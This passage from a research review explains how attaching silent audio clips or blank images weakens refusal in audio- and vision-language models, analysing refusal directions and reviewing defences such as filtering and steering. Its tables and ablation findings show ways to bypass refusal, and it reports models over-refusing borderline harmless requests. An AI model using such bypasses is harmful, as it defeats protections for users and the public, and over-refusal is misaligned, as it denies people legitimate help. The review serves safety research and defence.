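| Direction at layer 14 | -2.51 |
| Direction at layer 16 | -7.10 |
| Direction at layer 17 | -9.19 |
| Direction at layer 20 | -5.43 |

At layer 16, removing the fitted direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to just below zero, and putting back each prompt's original value along that direction recovered 95% of the drop. Removing random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02. Adding the fitted direction to harmless prompts raised their margin by 7.24.

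Foo and Lee found that removing the text-fitted direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 times the effect of removing the speech-fitted direction. The speech-fitted direction transferred less well to text, where removing it had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text-fitted one.

The tiny effect at the projector does not mean that refusal is independent of the audio. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's whole output to zero for 16 clips, the margin changed by -4.7. This figure does not estimate the effect of attaching a silent clip to a typed request, because the clips in their study contained the request and zeroing the output removed it. A silent clip leaves the typed request in place, and the encoder's output for silence is not zero.

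Foo and Lee could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly from the hidden states at layer 8, yet removing the direction there barely changed the margin. Clear separation in a plot or classifier therefore doesn't show that refusal depends on that layer alone. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, perhaps because later layers can undo a change made at only one layer.

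Some of the effect at layer 16 comes from wording. The harmful prompts were ordinary commands, but the harmless ones came from templates, so the fitted direction partly captured the difference in style. With naturally written harmless prompts, the effect shrank to -1.79, a quarter of its original size, but was still far larger than the -0.03 at layer 8.

A lower margin turned most of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, along with 49% of Voxtral's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. The starting margins may explain part of this. Subtracting each model's measured fall from its starting margin leaves about 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA2.5-Audio, still on the side of refusal, but -0.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni and -1.5 for Voxtral. The comparison is rough because the starting margins and the falls come from separate runs.

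Foo and Lee did not test typed requests with an irrelevant clip, so applying their results to silence is an inference, though a fairly natural one given how well the text-fitted direction transferred. If refusal of a typed request depends on the same direction, a clip could weaken refusal by moving the last position's hidden state along it.

### Splitting the shift into two parts

Any shift $d$ divides into a part along the refusal direction and a part across it:

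$$d = (r \cdot d)\,r + d_{\perp}$$

The number $r \cdot d$ is positive if the clip moves the state towards refusal and negative if it moves the state away. The remainder, $d_{\perp}$, is at right angles to $r$ and may carry other information, such as the presence of a recording. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same measure for images, defining the safety-relevant shift as the projection of the difference vector onto the refusal direction.

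At the end of the backbone, the effect of a shift on word scores can be calculated exactly. In their later work on reshaping hidden states, Yang and colleagues write the score for "I", the word that begins most refusals in the Qwen models, as $w \cdot v$, where $v$ is the final state at the last position and $w$ is a fixed list of weights for that word. If a clip changes $v$ by $\Delta v$, the score changes by $w \cdot \Delta v$. The difference between the scores for "I" and "Sure" changes by $(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}}) \cdot \Delta v$, so even a large shift doesn't affect this difference if it is at right angles to $w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}}$.

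A small example shows what this means for an earlier layer. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the state's value along $r$ is above 3, and that a harmful typed request has a value of 5. Three imaginary clips shift it as follows:

| Clip | Shift along $r$ | Shift across $r$ | Total length of shift | Cosine with $r$ | New value along $r$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -1 | 20 | 20.0 | -0.05 | 4 | Refuses |
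| B | -2.5 | 1 | 2.7 | -0.93 | 2.5 | Complies |
| C | -2.5 | 50 | 50.1 | -0.05 | 2.5 | Complies |

Clip A moves the state more than seven times as far as clip B, but only clip B removes the refusal. A plot of distances would therefore wrongly make clip A look much more dangerous. The cosine of the angle between the shift and $r$ is not enough to predict the result either, since it is the same for clips A and C but their results differ.

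Whether the model refuses also depends on the request's starting value. The model would stop refusing a borderline request with a value of 3.5 even with clip A. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) found this pattern in text models that wrongly refused harmless requests. The more strongly a request aligned with the refusal direction, the further its state had to move before the model accepted it. The same silent clip could therefore make a model answer some questions while it still refused others, even if the clip shifted them all equally.

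Most directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to $r$. A random one typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, with $r$. A random shift would therefore typically need a length of 128 to move the request in the example 2 units towards compliance. Real shifts are not random, because training shaped both the audio tokens and the backbone's response to them. A very large shift could still easily have a small effect on refusal, as Foo and Lee's random directions did.

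### Complications in reading the projection

The part of the shift across $r$ can also weaken the refusal signal, because Qwen and Llama backbones rescale each hidden state to a standard size before the next computation. Suppose the request in the example has 5 units along $r$ and 20 across it. Clip A removes only 1 unit along $r$ ($r \cdot d = -1$) but adds 20 units in a new direction at right angles to both. The value along $r$ then falls from 24% of the state's length to 14%, so the next layer would receive a much weaker refusal signal. Foo and Lee avoided this by restoring each state's length after removing the direction.

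Later layers can also turn a shift orthogonal to $r$ into one along $r$. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a separate direction for a compliant persona in two text models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and report that this persona controls whether refusal occurs. A clip that made the backbone act like an obliging transcriber might therefore cause little shift along $r$ in an early layer but still reduce refusal through its effect on later layers.

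Even the sign of $r \cdot d$ is uncertain in advance. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that images share a component aligned with the refusal direction, whether or not their content is safe. If audio tokens also have such a component, a silent clip could raise the projection onto that direction without making the model more likely to refuse, because part of the projection would reflect the presence of audio rather than harm.

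A clip might also narrow the difference between harmful and harmless requests. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports this effect in models that accept other kinds of input besides text. Larger drift was associated with weaker separation along the refusal direction and more harmful answers, and counteracting the drift restored the separation. For example, if harmless requests average 1 along $r$ and harmful ones 5, a clip that moves these averages to 2.5 and 3.5 reduces the separation from 4 to 1, even though the two shifts average to zero. A researcher who measured only harmful requests would find a shift of -1.5 and could mistake it for a general push towards compliance.

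If the clip pushed every request towards compliance, the model should refuse fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones. *AOR-Bench* deliberately produced both effects in three audio-language models, including Qwen2-Audio, by adding a fixed vector to their hidden states. If the clip instead narrowed the separation between harmful and harmless requests, some harmless requests should move closer to refusal.

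### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured $r \cdot d$ for typed harmful requests with silent clips. The experiment needs access to the model's hidden states but no new training, and the existing studies supply most of its parts:

1. Fit $r$ on typed harmful and harmless requests without audio, written in a similar style.
2. Check in the audio-language model that removing $r$ weakens refusal and adding it strengthens refusal, judging by written answers as well as the margin.
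3. Run each test request with and without the clip, and record $r \cdot d$, the length of $d$ and the change in $G$ at the last position for several layers.
4. Do the same for harmless requests.
5. Add only the part of the shift along $r$ to the text-only run, then only the part across it, and see which reproduces the change in refusals.

The choice of layer and position matters. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* selected a direction from the last position at layer 17 of 32 in Qwen 7B, the chat model that Yang and colleagues compare with the Qwen audio models. The same layer and position would be a sensible place to start with Qwen2-Audio. However, the last position is not always best. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures alignment with refusal at the last position in Qwen3-8B, but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B.

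The second step is necessary because a direction that appears to represent refusal may not control it. Lin and colleagues tested two directions fitted on spoken requests in Qwen2-Audio. Without any intervention, 51.60% of the model's answers to one set of spoken harmful questions were harmful. Adding a vector from the average harmful request to the average safe one raised this to 84.00%. This increase is not very surprising, since the vector points roughly opposite to Foo and Lee's refusal direction. But adding a vector from answered to refused requests, which should have strengthened refusal, raised the rate to 90.80%. Researchers would therefore learn little about refusal by projecting the effect of a silent clip onto this second vector.

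The fifth step tests whether the shift causes the drop in refusals. Suppose silence lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 85%. If adding $(r \cdot d)\,r$ to the text-only run produces the same drop, the shift along the refusal direction is enough to explain it. If only the part of the shift perpendicular to $r$ produces the drop, the clip lowers refusal in some other way. The reverse test would subtract the shift while the clip is attached, a kind of correction researchers have tried with images.

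*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides a close model for the third step. It computes the average shift that images cause in vision-language models, including in a blank-image condition, and compares that shift with a direction from unsafe to safe text. The paper reports cosines, but an audio version should also report $r \cdot d$ itself, because clips A and C in the example have equal cosines but different outcomes.

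Like changes in the refusal margin, the distribution of $r \cdot d$ across questions would help distinguish lost refusal from unstable answers. Mostly negative values would fit lost refusal, including the kind described in the association hypothesis. Values scattered around zero would fit instability, in which case the model would lose refusals mainly on borderline questions.

### Attention spread over many audio tokens

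The shift hypothesis does not say how the clip produces the shift. One possibility is that the audio tokens draw attention away from the request. In each layer, a position gathers information from earlier positions through attention, which gives each of them a weight. The weights add up to 1, so whatever goes to the audio is no longer available for the text. If every audio token has a relevance score of $s_a$ and every text token a score of $s_t$, the share of attention that goes to the audio is

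$$\frac{n_a e^{s_a}}{n_a e^{s_a} + n_t e^{s_t}}$$

With 250 audio tokens and 20 text tokens, the audio tokens receive 93% of the attention if all scores are equal, but only 8% if their scores are 5 points lower. A model that had not learned to give silent tokens low scores might therefore lose much of the information about what the user typed. Harmful requests would then look more like harmless ones along the refusal direction, because less of the information that makes them harmful would reach the last position.

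The number of tokens in a clip poorly explains the results on harmful requests. If it were decisive, longer clips should weaken refusal steadily, but the rates in the Qwen models went up and down with clip length, and two seconds of noise, about six tokens, had a strong effect on SALMONN. Token count does fit the reasoning experiments by Li and colleagues, in which longer silence changed more answers.

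Sun and colleagues' interventions also suggest that more than token count is involved. They weakened the signal at a late point in the audio pathway without changing the number of audio tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this lowered the influence rate of environmental sounds on ARC-Challenge from 8.19% to 6.14%, a drop that token count alone can't explain. Most of the effect remained, however, and in Phi-4-Multimodal the rate fell only from 22.53% to 21.93%.

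A direct test would block attention from the last position to the audio tokens while leaving those tokens in the prompt. If refusals returned, the last position must have been picking up information from the audio that suppressed refusal, or attending too little to the text because it was attending to the audio. If refusals did not return, the clip might be acting earlier, through the question's tokens, or through the label and markers around the audio.

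### A switch into an audio-description task

Another possibility is that a typed question with a clip resembles the model's audio training tasks, so the model responds with a description or an analysis instead of refusing. The resemblance would be stronger if the model hallucinated speech in a silent clip.

On its own, such a switch would produce irrelevant answers like SALMONN's. It could explain harmful answers only if it also suppressed refusal while the model still answered the typed question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* finds something similar in text models, which refuse less when they must answer a dangerous question by choosing a letter. The required form of the answer leaves little room for a refusal.

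Qwen2-Audio's answers to spoken requests are weak evidence of such a switch. Yang and colleagues found that its harmful answers often began by restating the question from the audio before giving the steps. But those clips contained speech and came with an instruction about the audio, and they did not report how answers began when the clip was silent.

The refusal margin could miss this kind of switch. "The", the natural start of "The audio is silent", is on neither of Foo and Lee's lists. If a clip made refusal and compliance openers both ten times less likely, the margin would stay the same even though the model would do either far less often. An answer beginning "I hear" would even count towards refusal, because "I" is on the refusal list. A study of silent clips should therefore record each list's total probability alongside the margin, and check whether the written answers begin by describing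 the recording.

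## Blank images in vision-language models

Researchers studied meaningless images before they studied meaningless sound. A vision-language model has much the same design as an audio-language model, with an image encoder in place of the audio encoder. Like a silent clip, a blank image adds vectors to the input without adding any content.

### Early tests

In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) sent 750 typed harmful instructions to six models, first alone and then with a blank 500-by-500-pixel image. They also sent the instructions to each model's text backbone. The table shows the share of answers that their automated judge labelled harmful.

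| Model | Text backbone | Model, text only | Model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.93% | 26.13% | 54.13% |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained with add-on weights | 28.93% | 26.67% | 51.73% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.13% | 8.67% | 34.00% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.13% | 2.80% | 8.80% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.50% | 0.00% | 23.33% |
| GPT-4V | 1.07% | 4.80% | 3.87% |

The blank image raised the rate of harmful answers in every model except GPT-4V. These rates are shares of all answers, like the per-attempt rate in audio research, so the increases can't come from spreading the same number of harmful answers over more questions. That explanation remains possible for some of the audio results.

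Image training had not made LLaVA-1.5 less safe on typed requests alone, since the model gave slightly fewer harmful answers than its backbone. Adding a blank image doubled its rate of harmful answers. Qwen-Audio, by contrast, gave more harmful answers than its backbone even without an audio clip.

The blank image raised MiniGPT-4's harmful answers from 21 to 66 out of 750, even though the model's backbone is frozen. An empty attachment can therefore weaken refusal without any change to the backbone's weights. As with DeSTA2.5-Audio, this does not rule out the association hypothesis, because training still changed the projector.

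Later work also credits the blank-image observation to *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper reports no test with a blank image. It used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless photo. Four of the five models tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the photos, compared with nearly 100% without them. But the photos relate to the questions (one about hurting people with skis comes with a picture of a skier), so the comparison can't separate the effect of a photo's content from the effect of attaching any image at all.

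Liu, Shang and colleagues made that separation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (October 2024). They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, ShareGPT4V, on VLSafe and on JailbreakLLMs, a set of 330 prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards. Each request came with a photo, a blank image, a photo altered with random noise, a written caption in place of the photo, or nothing. The table shows the share of answers that the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled unsafe.

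| Model and test set | Text only | Caption | Photo | Blank image | Noisy photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 1.91% | 5.52% | 61.53% | 56.87% | 57.21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, JailbreakLLMs | 12.73% | 4.85% | 21.52% | 23.94% | 25.76% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 0.68% | 1.25% | 31.80% | 38.51% | 32.88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, JailbreakLLMs | 3.03% | 1.82% | 12.42% | 16.29% | 14.77% |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 4.13% | 5.32% | 57.09% | 52.36% | 55.29% |
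| ShareGPT4V, JailbreakLLMs | 10.23% | 8.33% | 19.32% | 23.86% | 24.24% |

A blank image raised the rate of harmful responses about as much as a real photo did, so most of the photo's effect came from the presence of an image. A caption describing the photo's content had little effect on the rate or lowered it.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. The same blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate by 55 percentage points on VLSafe and by 11 on JailbreakLLMs. The 32.58-point rise in Qwen-Audio comes from a single set of questions, so another set might have given a very different figure.

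### Reversing the shift

Liu and colleagues proposed the shift hypothesis for images before Yang and colleagues did so for audio. To test it, Liu and colleagues tried to undo the shift. Their correction is

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

and works as follows:

1. Run the request with its original image and record the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, $h_o$.
2. Run the text alone and record the state $h_t$ at the same position.
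3. Run the text with a meaningless image and record $h_c$.
4. Subtract $h_c$ from $h_t$. The result points from the state with an empty image back to the state without one.
5. Add this difference to $h_o$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. A value of 0 changes nothing, and 1 applies the full correction.

The method does this at every layer. (A later equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the state further from the text.)

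Suppose a request's value along the refusal direction is 5 as text alone, 2 with an empty image and 2.5 with a photo. The full correction adds back the drop of 3 that any image would cause, which gives 2.5 + (5 - 2) = 5.5. It keeps the 0.5 by which this photo differs from an empty image, so in principle the model can still use what the photo shows.

On VLSafe with the original photos, the correction cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the 1.91% for text alone. The model could still answer ordinary questions about images, losing only about two points on each of two tests.

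Computing a separate correction for every request takes extra runs of the model, so Liu and colleagues also tried a single direction for all requests, which lowered the rate to 5.41%. They computed this direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Standard PCA subtracts the average first, so the shared direction may differ from the average shift.

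Liu and colleagues changed the hidden states while keeping the request, the image and the weights the same, and the unsafe rate fell by 58 points. This is stronger evidence for the shift hypothesis than a plot. A plot can show that the states moved when refusals fell, but the movement could be a harmless side effect of attaching an image, in which case reversing it should not bring refusals back.

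The result still doesn't prove the hypothesis. If the attached image is the same meaningless one used to compute the correction, then $h_o = h_c$, and the full correction gives $h^* = h_t$, replacing the state at the last position with the text-only state. The model should then begin its answer as it would without an image, whatever had weakened refusal. The image could have weakened it by moving the hidden state into an unfamiliar region, switching the model into describing images, or drawing attention away from the text.

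The correction seems to do more than restore the text-only state. On JailbreakLLMs prompts with a blank image, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 23.94% to 4.17%, well below the 12.73% for text alone. This may be because the method acts on every layer. Once an early layer is corrected, later layers may already receive a state close to the text-only one, so adding the full difference again could overshoot. Liu and colleagues do not report a control that adds random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

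Some corrected answers are also not refusals. With the full correction for each request, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the question about skis with "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." This counts as a success under the unsafe rate, just as an off-topic reply counts as harmless in audio studies. With the shared direction at full strength, the model gave general advice on skiing safely. At double strength, it said only that it was "not sure about something".

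### Which part of the shift matters

The correction reverses the whole shift, so it can't show which part weakens refusal. Two later papers disagree about this.

Zou and colleagues argue that images make harmful requests look safe to the model. They trained a classifier on the model's hidden states for text-only requests, and it told safe requests from unsafe ones with about 90% accuracy. When they applied it to requests with images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The model gave harmful answers more often when the shift from adding an image aligned more closely with the direction from unsafe to safe text.

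Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object that this explanation rests mainly on requests whose harmful part had moved from the text into the image, which changes the wording as well as adding an image. Wei and colleagues studied requests whose text stayed plainly harmful, which is closer to the case of a silent clip. Many of the harmful answers contained warnings about danger or illegality. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model answered were also distinct from those for harmless requests and for harmful requests it refused. They conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

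A warning in an answer is weak evidence of what happened before the model began to write, because the model may produce the warning after starting to comply. The separate clusters are better evidence, although Wei and colleagues sorted the requests by outcome before looking for differences between the groups.

The disagreement matters for audio because the two explanations predict different shifts in the model's hidden state. If silence makes a request look safe, it should move the hidden state towards those of harmless requests. If silence blocks refusal in some other way, a classifier could still label the state harmful. Liu and colleagues' full correction could restore refusal in either case.

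### The effect in newer models

Blank images have much less effect on most newer models, at least for clearly harmful requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten vision-language models in a study published in August 2026. The table shows how often each model refused typed harmful requests in three of the study's conditions.

| Model | Text only | Blank image | Random noise | Change with blank image, in points |
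|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 73.9% | -7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 84.5% | -5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.5% | -1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.1% | -1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | -0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.3% | -0.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.2% | +1.5 |
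| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 98.9% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 97.1% | +10.0 |

The average change with a blank image is close to zero, and seven of the ten models changed by less than 4 points. The largest change was towards more refusal, in Qwen3-VL-2B. This model also refused more harmless requests with a blank image (15.3% compared with 6.1%), so the image seems to make it more cautious in general.

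Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for individual neurons (single numbers inside the network) that refusal depends on. Using text requests, they found between 48 and 130 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. When they set these neurons to their average values for harmless requests, refusal of harmful typed requests fell by an average of 43 percentage points across the eight image conditions, including no image and a blank image. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and changing those had almost no effect on refusal of typed requests. Refusal therefore depends largely on the same text-related neurons whether or not an image is attached. This resembles Foo and Lee's finding that a refusal direction fitted on text also controls refusal of speech.

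The changes in the table are small partly because Li, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 472 requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. A model may refuse such requests by a wide margin, so even a sizeable shift might not change its answer.

In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues found much larger effects on less clear-cut requests. They attached blank images to harmful requests and to borderline ones, which sound harmful but are not. Each figure in the table comes from 100 requests.

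| Model | Borderline harmless requests refused, text only | With blank image | Harmful answers to harmful requests, text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% | 2% | 48% | 81% |

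Qwen3-VL-8B appears in both studies. A blank image changed its refusal rate by only 1.5 points on clearly harmful requests but raised it by 28 points on borderline harmless ones. A test that uses only clearly harmful requests can therefore miss most of the effect of an empty attachment. Tests of silent clips on newer audio-language models could have the same problem.

The blank image made refusal more common in four of these models but less common in Pixtral-12B, an open model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that 52 of Pixtral's 100 answers were harmless without an image. Adding the blank image made 37 of those 52 harmful (71%), while only 4 of the 48 harmful answers became harmless (8%). If the image had merely made answers less stable, similar shares of harmless and harmful answers should have changed. Pixtral's result is therefore good evidence that an empty attachment can make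 a model more willing to comply.

### How closely blank images resemble silent clips

LLaVA-1.5 scales every image to the same size and turns it into 576 tokens, so a blank image always adds the same amount to the input, whereas the silent clips in tests of Qwen2-Audio add more or less depending on their length.

Some newer vision-language models are more like Qwen2-Audio in this respect. Qwen3-VL-8B turns a 256-pixel-wide blank square into 64 tokens and a 1,536-pixel-wide one into 2,304. Zhang and colleagues used this to test whether the number of tokens explains the effect. With no image, the model refused 54% of the borderline harmless requests. Blank squares of three increasing sizes raised this to 73%, 76% and 86%. With neutral filler text of about the same token length as each image, the refusal rates were 47%, 50% and 54%, so a longer input alone does not explain the increase.

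The image result comes from one model and concerns an increase in refusal, so length could still contribute to a loss of refusal in an audio-language model.

The text that announces an attachment may also affect how often a model refuses. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a blank image had almost no effect, but a system prompt that mentioned an attached file did. With nothing attached, the model refused 14% of the borderline requests without a system prompt, 24% when a system prompt told it to respond to the text, and 40% when the prompt added that any attached file was a placeholder with no information about the request. The label and markers around an audio clip could have a similar effect.

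Phantom speech has no exact visual counterpart, but Zhang and colleagues cite research on a different error, in which vision-language models treated something named in the text as though it were in the image when it was not. That imagined content comes from the typed request, whereas phantom speech could add words the user never typed. Neither error has a proven link to refusal. Because the errors differ, an explanation that works for blank images might not work for silence.

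For images, Liu and colleagues measured hidden states at the last position of the prompt, both for their plots and for their correction, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged them over the whole query for their audio plots. The image studies therefore give better evidence that an empty attachment changes the states on which refusal depends. They make a similar change in audio-language models plausible, but they can't show how large it would be or whether it would move the states away from refusal.

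In both fields, most of the large drops in refusal come from older models. LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, is about as old as the audio-language models that Yang and colleagues tested. Developers may have made newer vision-language models more robust by including images in safety training, but this would not necessarily help with sound. Savoldi and colleagues found that meaningless clips still affected several newer audio-language models, so small effects in recent vision-language models do not guarantee small effects in recent audio-language models. These results do not establish that audio has a larger effect than images, because the tests used different requests and a different judge from the ten-model image study.

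## Ways to restore refusal when a clip is attached

### Filtering the input

The most direct fix is to remove a meaningless clip before it reaches the model. An application can run a voice activity detector on each attachment and, if it detects no speech, send only the typed request. The model then refuses as often as it does without audio. That may not be enough, since some models, such as SALMONN-13B, often give harmful answers to text alone.

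A program can identify digital silence without a detector by checking whether every sample is zero. Other clips without speech are harder to handle, since the sound may be what the user is asking about. If someone types "What is wrong with this engine?" and attaches a recording, a filter that keeps only speech will remove the engine sound. A filter that also kept environmental sounds would preserve it, but would let through sounds unrelated to the request. Savoldi and colleagues found that background noise also made several models give more harmful answers.

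An application can instead keep the clip and check the typed request separately with a text classifier. It can also run the model once on the request without the clip, and refuse if the model does. The clip can't influence this text-only run, so the rate of harmful answers can't exceed the rate at which the model fails to refuse the same requests as text.

The second method requires an extra run for every message with an attachment. Either check can also block a harmless request whose meaning depends on the sound. *AOR-Bench* has spoken examples. In a sample of its recordings, human annotators judged 92.0% harmful from the speech alone, but 95.3% harmless with the background sound. A check based only on the words would wrongly block most of them.

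*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) measured how well a separate safety filter can judge audio. One part of the filter looks for cues in the sound itself, such as gunfire or a child's voice. The other transcribes any speech with Whisper and classifies the transcript. Rules then combine the two results, for example by blocking sexual content in a child's voice.

AudioGuard correctly labeled 87.6% of clips of harmful sounds without speech, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for GPT-Audio. In a separate test, its sound-detecting part alone was 81.5% accurate on such clips. The full system took about 1.4 seconds per clip, which would be a noticeable delay in conversation.

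AudioGuard as it stands would not solve the problem of silent clips, because it judges only the audio. A silent clip contains no dangerous sound or harmful speech, so AudioGuard should let it through, and the model would then receive the typed request with the clip still attached. A developer would also have to run the text classifier on the typed request, a combination Kang and colleagues did not test.

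### Steering with a vector derived from text

When a task requires the audio, developers can instead use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states while it writes, to make a behaviour such as refusal more likely. Lin and colleagues developed SARSteer, a steering method for audio-language models, after vectors fitted on spoken requests made Qwen2-Audio give more harmful answers.

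They attribute that failure to how the model represents speech. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests had a similarity of 0.67 when the requests were typed but only 0.06 when they were spoken. They argue that speech therefore offers no reliable direction from one group to the other. However, Foo and Lee fitted a direction on speech that did control the refusal margin in Qwen2.5-Omni. Vectors derived from audio can work, but whether they do seems to depend heavily on how researchers fit them.

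SARSteer gets its vector from a typed refusal:

1. Run 100 harmful spoken requests through the model, each with a typed instruction. Run them again with the sentence "I cannot assist with that." added to the typed text.
2. At each layer, subtract the average last-position state of the first run from that of the second. The audio is the same in both runs, so the difference $v$ reflects the added refusal.
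3. Run 100 harmless spoken requests and use principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which their hidden states vary most. Remove these directions from $v$, so that steering disturbs harmless requests less.
4. Add a small multiple of the result to the hidden states as the model writes its answer.

If the columns of $U$ are the ten directions, steps 3 and 4 are

$$v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,v, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_\perp$$

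with $\alpha = 0.1$. The method needs no training, and preparing the vector took less than five minutes.

Lin and colleagues judged it partly by a balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused, so a model that refuses everything scores only 50%. The table shows results on 250 harmful spoken questions from FigStep and their harmless counterparts.

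| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, with SARSteer | Balanced refusal, before | Balanced refusal, with SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 10.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 31.2% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 5.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% |

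SARSteer reduced harmful answers in all six models, but by very different amounts. In the last three, the balanced refusal rate fell slightly.

None of these tests paired a typed harmful request with a meaningless clip. Lin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to spoken requests, at about the level of Li and colleagues' main noise condition, and SARSteer cut Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 27.2% to 7.2%. This result doesn't show what happens when the request is typed.

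They also applied SARSteer to Qwen2, a text model, using typed FigStep questions. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 10.4%, a difference of one question. Qwen2 already refused most of these requests, so steering had less room to increase refusals than it would in a model that refused less often because of a clip. Still, the result doesn't directly support using the method on typed requests.

A version for silent clips could compute $v$ from harmful typed requests with silence attached. The harmless examples in step 3 should also be typed requests with silence attached. Otherwise the method would protect the states typical of harmless speech, which may differ from those of harmless text with a silent clip.

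### Centring the hidden states before steering

SARSteer adds the same vector whether or not a request is harmful. Modality-agnostic refusal steering (MARS), the method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, first estimates whether the model should refuse.

Because even harmless images can shift hidden states along the refusal direction, MARS measures that shift with plain images in random colours, the visual equivalent of empty clips. It averages their hidden states to get $\mu$, subtracts this from the current state $h$, and measures what remains along the refusal direction $r$, which it fits on text alone:

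$$s = \max\big(0,\; r \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,r, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

If the centred value is negative, $s$ is zero and the model continues unchanged. If it is positive, MARS pushes the state towards refusal.

Suppose meaningless clips have an average value of 2 along $r$, a harmless request with a clip has a value of 1, and a harmful one has a value of 4. Without centring, both requests have positive values and get a push towards refusal. Centring subtracts 2, which leaves -1 and 2, so only the harmful request gets a push.

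MARS sets $\alpha$ so that the push is almost exactly as long as the distance from the centred state to the average state for accepted text requests or the average state for refused ones, whichever is nearer. Its length therefore doesn't depend on how far the centred value is above zero, so a harmless request whose value is just above zero can get a large push.

In an image-captioning test, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% on unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% on safe ones. InternVL3.5's rate rose from 11.2% to 70.4% on unsafe images and from 0.5% to 10.3% on safe ones. Some models needed centring. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without it and 7.3% with it. On video, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal of harmful requests from 28.8% to 88.2%.

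Four of the five models kept their accuracy on general image questions after the safety repair. The fifth, Qwen3.5, fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on one test and from 35.6% to 24.5% on another.

The tests did not include audio. An audio version could compute $\mu$ from silence and noise attached to neutral text. It would probably need separate averages for silence and for different kinds of noise, since SALMONN's hidden states responded very differently to silence than to noise. If a clip had made harmful and harmless requests look alike along $r$, centring could not separate them again, because it moves both by the same amount.

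A simpler alternative is to subtract the average shift that an attachment causes, as Liu and colleagues did with blank images. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests with images from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length had no effect. The shift has to be measured separately for each model family.

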